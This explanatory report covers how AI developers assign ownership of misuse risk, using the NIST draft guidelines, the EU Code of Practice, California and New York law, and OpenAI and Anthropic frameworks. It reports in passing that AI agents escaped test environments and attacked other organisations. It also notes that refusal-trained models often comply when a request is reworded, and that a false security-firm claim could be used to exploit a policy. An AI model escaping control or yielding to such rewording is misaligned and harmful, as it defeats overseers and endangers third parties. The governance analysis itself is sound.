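# Who owns misuse risk assessment inside AI developers, and how safety, policy and product teams communicate about it

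## What misuse risk assessment is and which teams do it

Misuse risk assessment means identifying who might deliberately use an AI model to cause harm, and how, and estimating how likely and how serious that harm is. Companies that build large models do this before they release a model and while customers use it. A chatbot accidentally giving a patient the wrong dose is not misuse, nor is an AI agent breaking into a server when nobody asked it to, because neither involves a malicious user.

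*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is one of the fullest public descriptions of misuse risk assessment. It is a set of voluntary guidelines, numbered AI 800-1, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that could help with seriously harmful tasks as well as ordinary ones. NIST treats risk as a combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the size of the harm. Its examples range from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons through cyberattacks to sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent, so they include both catastrophes that nobody has yet seen and abuse that goes on every day.

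The guidelines are a draft and may well stay one. The agency published a first version in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments on the second until 15 March of that year. NIST (2026), a list of publications dated 2 March, still listed the second version as a current draft. That is weak evidence, since the list also keeps the July 2024 version that the second one replaced, but no final version has been found. The draft was written by the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, a move away from "safety" according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The body has since changed its name again, and the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards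 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guidelines and model testing among its tasks but doesn't mention the draft, AI 800-1. No developer has to follow the draft, but it describes the steps carefully.

### The steps of an assessment

The sequence starts before the developer trains the model. NIST recommends forecasting the planned model's capabilities by looking at "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities. The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse the proxies, how useful they are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or restricting who gets access. The forecast is less reliable when the planned model differs more from its proxies. If the forecast doesn't rule out that the model will need stronger safeguards,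 the developer should consider testing it more often during development.

The next step is to write threat profiles. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete to cause harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. In an invented example, a small criminal group with little technical skill wants to extort money from a hospital by locking its computer files. The group has to trick an employee into giving it access, find the important systems, lock them and collect the ransom. A model that writes fluent, convincing business email would help a good deal with tricking the employee. It might help somewhat with the work inside the hospital's network, and hardly at all with collecting the ransom. The harm would be cancelled operations as well as the ransom. A state that wanted to disrupt the same hospital would need a separate profile, because it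 would have different skills and aims and get different help from the model.

For each profile the developer then estimates likelihood and impact. NIST prescribes no formula and accepts estimates in words as well as in numbers, but simple arithmetic shows what has to go in:

expected harm = number of groups that try × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Suppose that 50 such groups try each year and one in ten succeeds. That makes five hospitals. Suppose also that the new model draws in ten more groups, because the work now looks easier, and raises the chance of success to 12%. Sixty groups at 12% makes 7.2 hospitals. The marginal risk, the part that the model adds, is 2.2 hospitals a year, and that is the figure the assessment is after. (Every number here is made up. In practice nobody has them, which is much of the difficulty.)

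A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what counts as the baseline. NIST counts the tools the actor already has, including other AI models, and existing defences such as limits on physical materials. This is reasonable because a model that repeats what any search engine finds does little extra damage, and a developer that counted the whole 7.2 would be attributing to its model crimes that would have happened anyway. But if a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, the marginal risk of the next one is close to zero. Several developers, each measuring against the others, could all honestly conclude that they add very little risk while the number of locked hospitals rises. The draft also recommends updating the estimates as conditions change, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the updated baseline includes the rivals' models.

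Once a model exists, the developer can measure some of what it previously had to forecast. NIST suggests starting with quick automated tests, then using slower, more realistic ones if the first tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. For the hospital profile, that might mean a set of questions on network security, followed by an exercise on a simulated network. The testers should try to get the model's best performance through better prompts, extra software or further training, since a determined criminal would do the same. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, then tries to get past the safeguards. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called residual risk. The draft advises leaving a margin of safety because attackers go on learning after release. If the developer still can't manage the risk, the draft advises changing or delaying the release.

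None of this measures the risk precisely. NIST acknowledges that performance on one task may reveal little about performance on a seemingly related one, that a model trained to refuse a request will often comply when someone rewords it, and that realistically imitating a malicious actor could itself be dangerous or unethical. Someone has to judge what an ambiguous result means, and people in different jobs will judge it differently.

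### Testing a model and reviewing an account

Assessment before release covers a model and everyone who might use it, rather than a particular suspect. Test results, expert opinion and experience with earlier models inform the decision on whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. The assessment may take weeks. A decision that is too strict or too lenient affects a great many people slightly or, in the worst case, severely.

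Account review takes place after release and starts from one customer's activity. For example, an automated filter might flag a series of requests for emails that pose as a hospital's IT department. The reviewer has to work out whether the customer is a criminal, a novelist, or a security firm hired by the hospital to test its staff, and the requests may look much the same in all three cases. The developer can then do nothing, send a warning, close the account, or make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. It may have only hours to decide, and wrongly referring a user or failing to make a needed referral harms an identifiable person.

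The two kinds of work depend on each other. Reviewers need threat profiles to know what to look for, and testers need the reviewers' cases to check whether their forecasts came true. NIST asks for both kinds of work, including a comparison of past predictions with what happened. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described a feedback loop in which the teams monitoring use passed what they learned back to the safety teams upstream.

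The loop breaks when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. People who run a copy on their own computers have no account for the developer to review, and the developer can't take the copy back. It therefore has to rely almost entirely on the assessment before release.

### What each team knows and wants

The table below gives a typical division of the work, but team names and boundaries vary by company. In a small company, the same person may do several of these jobs. At OpenAI in early 2025, the "platform safety" teams wrote the usage policies, monitored use and took action against offenders, which covers at least two rows of the table.

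| Team | What it knows | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | What the model can do when skilled testers push it, and how far to trust the tests | Time and access enough for a sound result |
| Safeguards, or trust and safety | How often the filters catch misuse, miss it or block innocent users | Measures that work at scale with few false alarms |
| Investigations | How particular offenders behave, across accounts and over months | To understand a case fully before the offender notices |
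| Product policy | What the usage rules allow, and which cases fall between them | Rules that apply alike to every customer |
| Legal | What the company must disclose, may disclose and may not | Decisions it can defend in court |
| Security | Who attacks the company, and with what tools | To keep thieves and disloyal insiders away from the model |
| Product | What customers do with the model, and what a delay costs | A useful model, released on time |

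No single team has all the figures needed to estimate the risk in the hospital example. Safety researchers can estimate how much the model raises the chance of success, at least on a simulated network. Their estimate is for a model without safeguards, so the safeguards team has to work out how much the filters lower it. The number of groups that try is harder to estimate, because investigators see only those caught using this company's model, not those that used a competitor's. Security staff probably know best what such groups achieved before the model existed. Hospitals and health authorities, rather than the company, have the figures for the harm per success.

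Some of the facts that matter don't look related to safety. If the product team plans to build the model into an email program, for example, that feature changes the profile for a tester, because the criminal group could then write and send its messages in the same place. A test of the model alone would miss this. NIST recommends testing both the model alone and the finished system, but that only helps if the testers know what the finished system will be. The policy team may also have just agreed to let security firms write fake phishing emails for training. The rule is sensible, but any criminal could try to exploit it by telling the model they work for a security firm.

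The teams can also disagree when everyone is doing their job properly. A researcher may want to give the red team three more weeks when a product manager has already promised customers a release date. An investigator may want to leave an account open to see who else is involved, while the safeguards team wants it closed today.

Even together, the seven teams would lack some of the knowledge needed to assess the most serious risks. According to NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, developers understand what their models can do, while government agencies have sensitive information about threat actors and past incidents. Developers may not employ, or even have access to, the specialists needed to assess these risks. NIST also suggests in the draft that detailed threat scenarios and newly discovered routes to harm may be suitable only for a limited group. That suggestion concerns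 readers outside the company, but the same caution presumably applies inside it, so some of the people who run the filters would not be told everything the filters are meant to prevent.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

An outsider who asks such a company who is responsible for the hospital risk could get four different names, all of them correct.

The researcher who runs the tests and writes up the results does the assessment. The lawyer and the policy specialist who comment on the write-up advise on it, and the executive who approves the release makes the decision. Someone may also be accountable for the result, and have to explain to the board, a regulator or a court what the company knew about the risk and what it did. NIST largely leaves open who should fill these roles. It addresses its recommendations to "organizations", and its most relevant guidance is on incident response, where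 it asks for clear responsibilities and a written summary of roles.

Companies often separate the roles on purpose. As OpenAI described its process in early 2025, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to leadership, and a board committee could delay a release. One good reason for the split is that a researcher who also had to weigh lost revenue might, without being dishonest, start to interpret the results more favorably. But the split also means that people can have one kind of responsibility while they or their colleagues wrongly assume they have another.

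The person who shapes a decision about misuse risk may not be the one who formally makes it or answers for it. A product manager who sets the launch for two weeks after training ends has decided how much testing will take place, though no organisation chart shows her as a decision-maker on safety, and nobody will ask her about it if the testing turns out to have been too short. The head of safeguards may have asked for a delay and lost the argument, yet he is the one the board calls in after the first attack on a hospital. A lawyer who advises against a referral neither makes the decision nor answers for it, but the advice may settle the matter if nobody else in the room feels able to overrule a lawyer. In a company of ten people, one founder may do the assessment, make the decision and answer for it, which avoids confusion but leaves nobody to check the founder's judgement.

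A risk owner is the one person or role accountable for making sure that a given risk is assessed, handled and reported. The owner must see that somebody runs the tests, that the results reach whoever makes the final decision, and that the company acts on that decision, but doesn't have to run the tests or make the decision personally. A company can have several owners, such as one for biological weapons and another for fraud, but each risk has only one. A committee doesn't fit the definition because each member can assume that another is following up.

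Ownership in this sense is a duty and gives no powers by itself. Powers come from documented authority, a written statement of what a role may decide, stop, demand or escalate (pass a finding or disagreement to someone with more authority). For example, it might allow the head of safeguards to close an account on his own judgement, hold a launch for up to five days, demand test results from the research team within two days, and take a dispute with the product team straight to the chief executive. Even with these powers, the decision to launch could remain with the chief executive.

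## What laws and standards require developers to assign

The European Union has gone furthest in telling AI developers how to divide responsibility for risk, but its rules do not require a single owner for each risk or a written statement of what that owner may do. California and New York leave the division almost entirely to the companies, though both set deadlines for reporting incidents, and California also requires a channel for employees to raise concerns.

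The EU's detailed provisions are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 (final text reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and only their "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that frontier capabilities could cause. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control over a model as examples of systemic risks. The same set of roles therefore covers both misuse and harmful acts that nobody asked for, but probably not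 ordinary fraud.

### The four responsibilities in Commitment 8

Measure 8.1, the first of three under Commitment 8, requires companies that sign the Code to define four responsibilities clearly. Oversight means supervising the whole process for managing systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. Someone else must support and monitor that work, and a fourth party must assure the board that it is adequate. The company divides these duties to suit its structure among the board or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal or external auditors it has.

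The measure also describes one arrangement that creates a presumption of compliance. A board committee is responsible for oversight. The risk owners are executives who already run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, and they delegate narrower duties to the managers of particular research areas or products. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, which includes conducting the risk assessments, and must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone similar, provides assurance. Smaller companies can use a simpler version, in which one board member may handle most of the oversight.

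The head of product is presumably made the owner of a risk because whoever controls the product can change it. In the example of criminals who extort money from a hospital, the head of product can decide to keep the model out of the email program, whereas a safety team could only object. The arrangement also makes it harder for product managers to treat safety as somebody else's job. However, it creates a conflict of interest, because the head of product has a launch date to meet. The Code reduces this conflict by giving the risk assessments to an executive who isn't responsible for launching anything.

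The Code is less clear about what happens when those two executives disagree. Suppose the chief risk officer concludes that the model would help extortionists considerably, but the head of product thinks the filters are good enough. The Code requires the company to determine that the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead, but Measure 8.1 doesn't give the chief risk officer the power to hold the launch or the right to take the dispute to the board. A company can comply without granting either, though it probably should write both into its own rules.

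The Code also doesn't require a single owner for each risk. Its presumed arrangement refers to "suitable members" of management, so the heads of research and product could share the hospital risk, which has the same weakness as giving it to a committee.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge to the people with these responsibilities. Computing power is included because serious tests need a lot of it, and the teams that train and run models need the same chips. Of these resources, access to information comes closest to a power to demand test results from another team. The Code requires resources to be appropriate for the risks but doesn't set amounts.

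Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" and mostly lists possible signs of one. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions. Pay and promotion don't reward people for playing risks down. Anonymous surveys find that employees know where to raise a concern and feel comfortable doing so, and the company acts on the reports it gets. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against anyone who takes well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities. These are fairly good signs, and an outsider could check several of them. But the Code presents them as examples, so a company that runs no survey might still satisfy the measure.

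The Code has stronger documentation requirements. Measure 1.1 requires a company's safety framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, receives the framework unredacted. The company must also explain to the AI Office how it decided to proceed with each new model, though the public may see only summaries.

### What the Commission can enforce

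Signing the Code is voluntary. The binding duties are in the EU's AI Act. Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models against cyberattack. The article doesn't mention roles or owners. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, although under its own terms adherence isn't conclusive evidence.

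The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies outside the Code must show by other means that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and they may face more requests for information. Commitment 8 therefore puts some pressure on them too.

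The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. According to its AI Act Service Desk, it can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine under Article 101, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

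A company can't be fined just for dividing responsibility unclearly. The Commission would apparently have to show that this led the company to break the Act, perhaps by leaving a risk unassessed. The Commission could also argue that it may ask a company to appoint an owner under Article 93. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the article allows it to request mitigation measures after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Code's glossary counts governance, including Commitment 8, as a form of mitigation, but that doesn't settle what "mitigation" means in the Act, and the argument is untested.

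So far the Commission has mostly asked questions, and it prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The published accounts don't mention questions about who inside the company is responsible for what.

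In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The duty to report serious incidents covers such escapes as well as misuse. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Companies can't report incidents they don't know about. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that formal proceedings were planned, but the Commission would confirm only that it had requested information.

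### The three lines model and internal audit

The Code's four responsibilities closely match the three lines model, a way of dividing risk work that is common in banking and other industries. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020). The first line runs an activity and manages its risks. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their work properly and is accountable to the board, independently of management.

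| Responsibility in the Code | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Heads of research and product, and managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer or similar, with no research or product duties | Second line |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate | Third line; outside auditors stand apart from all three |
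| Oversight | Board committee or another independent body | Governing body, to which the lines answer |

In the hospital example, the manager who builds the model into an email program is in the first line. The specialists who estimate how much it would help criminals are in the second, provided they don't also work for the product team. An internal auditor would review the specialists' tests rather than repeat them, checking whether they covered the finished product, whether the results reached the person who approved the release, and whether anyone shortened the work to meet the launch date.

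Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued for this division in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He expected it to help companies find risks that no team was covering, make their existing risk work more effective, and help boards supervise management.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) focuses on the third line, internal audit. Schuett argues that the board needs an accurate picture of risk early on, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and it is hard to stop a model from doing harm after release. The board may not get that picture if it is briefed only by the executives whose work it is supposed to judge. Auditors who report directly to the board could find practices that exist on paper but don't work, and could hear employees' concerns. Schuett accepts that this might not be enough.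 His case rests on reasoning and on practice in other industries, since there were hardly any results from AI developers to measure.

Critics of the three lines of defence model object that it adds layers of review without making them independent. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) described how the three-line model had failed in banks. First-line staff had incentives to take risks, second-line staff often lacked the independence or skill to challenge them, and internal auditors sometimes assessed risk poorly. The same could happen at an AI developer, where the chief risk officer may own shares that rise with a successful launch, and the auditor may have to ask the researchers who ran a test to explain what it means. If each line relies on another's approval, a decision approved by all three can rest on one person's judgement.

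The objection is more persuasive against the second line than against the third. A chief executive can quietly overrule a risk team that reports to them, whereas an audit team that reports to the board at least gives someone outside management a separate account. That helps only if the directors will act on it and the auditors understand the models well enough to spot a wrong explanation. The Code includes an internal audit team in the presumed arrangement but doesn't require one, since it also accepts an equivalent.

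### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A serious incident tests a company's roles and channels, because the law gives the company a fixed time to tell the authorities. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm in which the model was involved. It is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days after that.

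The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The Code doesn't specify whose awareness counts. Suppose an investigator learns on a Monday that the gang used the company's model to break into the hospital, and the legal team hears about it the following Monday. If the investigator's knowledge counts as the company's, the five days have already passed. One recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the relevant information is often scattered and that a company may have lost or overwritten some of it by the time it learns of an incident. The drafters wanted companies to have ways of keeping track of this information beforehand.

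California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

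California's definitions are much narrower than the EU's. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. A gang that used a model to write phishing emails and then attacked one hospital would almost certainly meet neither condition, so the developer would have no duty to report the attack under SB 53. The Code could require a report of the same attack within days. These reports are not referrals, since they are mainly meant to tell a public body about an event rather than to identify a suspect, although California's 24-hour rule may bring in the police.

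### Governance and employee channels in state law

SB 53 applies its fuller governance duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computation. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their "internal governance practices" for carrying out the rest of the framework. The act doesn't require a particular role, committee or reporting line.

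The company's own wording then has legal force, because the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. If a developer writes that "the head of safeguards may hold any launch for five days," the state can enforce that promise, whereas "senior leaders review significant risks" commits the developer to very little. The law may therefore encourage companies to stay vague about the powers that would help most.

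SB 53 is much more specific about employees. Large developers must give certain staff a way to anonymously report a serious danger or a breach of the act. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. That timetable makes it harder for a middle manager to hold back a warning. But the provisions protect only employees, such as safety researchers, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who noticed a suspicious customer would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

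The act doesn't require an independent audit. A large developer must publicly describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to requiring a named owner, because large developers would have had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the act largely into line with California's law, including its general wording on internal governance. Even the earlier version would have made those personnel responsible only for following the law, which is a broader and vaguer job than owning a particular risk.

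### Documented roles in the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) deals with communication between teams more directly than any of these laws. It is voluntary, covers all kinds of AI, and predates NIST's draft on misuse. Item 2.1 of its "Govern" function calls for organisations to document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and to make them clear throughout the organisation. Item 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. Item 4.2 calls for teams to document the risks of the systems they work on and communicate about the systems' effects. Item 4.3 calls for practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information.

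A company that followed item 2.1 properly would have to write down, for instance, that the investigations team tells the safety researchers about new kinds of phishing, and how, which is more useful than an organisation chart. But the framework gives no one the power to make the researchers act on what they hear, and NIST cannot check whether anyone follows it.

The table compares what each instrument requires or, for the voluntary ones, recommends.

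| Instrument | Role | Named person | Written authority | Communication channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | No | No | No | Incident reports to the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) | Yes, four responsibilities | Executives by position in the presumed arrangement, but no single owner for each risk | Responsibilities in writing, without specific powers | Incident reports with deadlines; internal channels as an example of good culture |
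| California SB 53 (binding) | No, only a description of internal governance | No | Only what the company chooses to write | Anonymous internal process with monthly and quarterly updates; incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | No, only a description of internal governance | Not in its wording on internal governance | Only what the company chooses to write | Incident reports within 72 hours |
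| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Yes, documented roles | No, executive leadership as a group | Responsibilities in writing, without specific powers | Yes, documented lines of communication between teams |

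## Who assesses, advises and decides in the developers' own documents

The law leaves most of this division to the companies, so their own documents are the best public evidence of how they divide the work. The main documents are safety frameworks, which set out how a developer assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a set level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024.

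OpenAI gives the final decision on a release to its chief executive. Anthropic gives it to the chief executive and a designated officer together, and Google DeepMind apparently gives it to a committee. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the people who did the assessment a right to appeal.

### Advice and decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research. Misuse is a central concern in the first two areas. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if, for example, it gives people with basic technical training enough extra help to make a known biological weapon. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

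Two reports inform the decision. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests and anything that should affect how people interpret them. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could occur, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI doesn't name the team that writes either report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company.

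The group only advises on the release itself. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. OpenAI wants these suggestions to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. Nothing in the framework prevents the chief executive from designating the head of product. Whoever decides can accept the remaining risk, reject the group's advice, or decide without consulting the group. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

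The group has more influence earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it finds that a model is below High, the framework doesn't require extra safeguards and the chief executive has little left to decide. The chief executive can presumably overrule these findings too, since the framework gives leadership "all final decisions". But a technical finding is harder to dismiss than a recommendation to wait, so the group's view of the test results may well matter more than its advice on the launch.

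The group isn't independent of the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who recommends delay too often may not get a second term. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one, which partly solves the problem of shared ownership in a committee. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, which brings in fresh judgement but could lose the experience of whoever handled earlier difficult cases. Leadership can reappoint members to preserve some of that experience.

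The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive. It can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. This is the strongest formal check in the framework, but leadership doesn't have to tell the committee about a disputed release before the launch. If the board found out afterwards, it would have to withdraw a product that customers already use, which would be impossible if OpenAI had published the model's weights.

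The framework is much stricter about Critical models. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate. The framework doesn't say who orders the halt, so this decision too presumably falls to the chief executive.

### Legal responsibility at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet the new laws. It is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must have under the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

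Section 6, "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", is four short paragraphs long and assigns responsibility mainly to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Both companies maintain internal governance structures, including legal and compliance reviews. For more detail, the section refers the reader to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which describes the advisory group, the chief executive and the board committee.

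The next section, on how OpenAI amends the document, names more individual jobs than the section on responsibility. The Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel can all propose changes, as can the Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership. The legal team oversees the process. Neither section states what the Head of Preparedness can decide about a model.

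The Code sets out four responsibilities, but only oversight is clearly assigned in this text. The advisory group does some of the support and monitoring, and the legal and compliance reviews come closest to assurance. OpenAI doesn't name an owner for cyber risk, biological risk or any other category. It may have done so in the fuller version that the European Commission's AI Office receives.

As the provider, OpenAI Ireland would have to answer for a model that the Commission found had broken the rules, but Appendix B gives the release decision to the chief executive. Neither document explains whether the Irish directors could stop the chief executive from launching a model in the EU. The Irish board would be in a weak position if its oversight only meant reading reports about decisions made in California.

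California also has hardly anything to enforce in Section 6 under SB 53, because OpenAI promises so little there. One could argue that the section's reference to Appendix B makes the more specific arrangements in that appendix part of the framework and so enforceable, but a court might reject this because OpenAI introduces them only as "additional detail".

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for judging how severe an incident is and notifying "appropriate internal teams". An incident might first be noticed through automated monitoring, an employee, a customer's support ticket, a regulator or the press. OpenAI describes the next step, deciding whether the law requires a report, but doesn't say who makes that decision, although under the Code the deadline for reporting can be as short as two days.

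### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and oversees whether the work gets enough resources. The officer also receives reports of noncompliance, decides how to interpret the policy in unclear cases, and proposes changes to it. This role is much closer to a risk owner with documented authority than anything in OpenAI's two documents.

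The officer's most important task concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's publicly released models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and outside experts usually comment too. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development and release can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board.

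The policy requires both of them to approve a release, which suggests that either can block it. But Anthropic has no written procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The policy also doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer. If the chief executive has those powers, the officer's veto depends a good deal on their willingness to risk the job.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable. Otherwise they receive the decision after it is made, and the policy gives them no explicit power to reverse it. OpenAI's framework, as written, is stronger on this point.

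The officer is also responsible for a policy rather than a particular risk, so the same person answers for biological weapons and for sabotage by a misaligned model, which require quite different expertise. The policy doesn't give the officer the right to demand test results from another team by a certain date, though a sensible research team would be unlikely to refuse the person who approves its models.

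Another gap is that Anthropic doesn't bar the officer from also running research or product development, whereas the EU Code's presumed arrangement does. The outside experts who review Anthropic's reports, by contrast, may not have a financial interest in the company or share a home with one of its employees.

Risk Reports don't coincide with every launch. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The policy sets out joint approval by the chief executive and the officer for Risk Reports, but not for these separate analyses. For a launch between reports, the internal check written into the policy seems to be the officer's general duty to approve relevant decisions.

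### From fixed thresholds to judgement

The officer's role has changed along with the rest of the policy. Before February 2026, the policy linked levels of capability to the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that the policy also implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that implied promise. It kept the existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. The Risk Reports and a public "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals took their place.

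Anthropic's main reason was that one company's pause might let less careful competitors take the lead. Its other reasons bear more directly on who decides what. In a post introducing the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

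Williams and Freund also describe an incentive problem in the old version. A company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means very costly safeguards or even a pause. A policy that looked strict could therefore have given a misleading picture of the risk.

This is a fair criticism, but the new version makes the officer's job harder in another way. Under a fixed rule, an officer who wanted to delay a model because its safeguards weren't ready could point to the rule. Now the officer will more often have to persuade the chief executive that the risk outweighs the benefits of the launch, when the benefits are easier to see. The officer has the same power to approve as before, but less written text to support a refusal.

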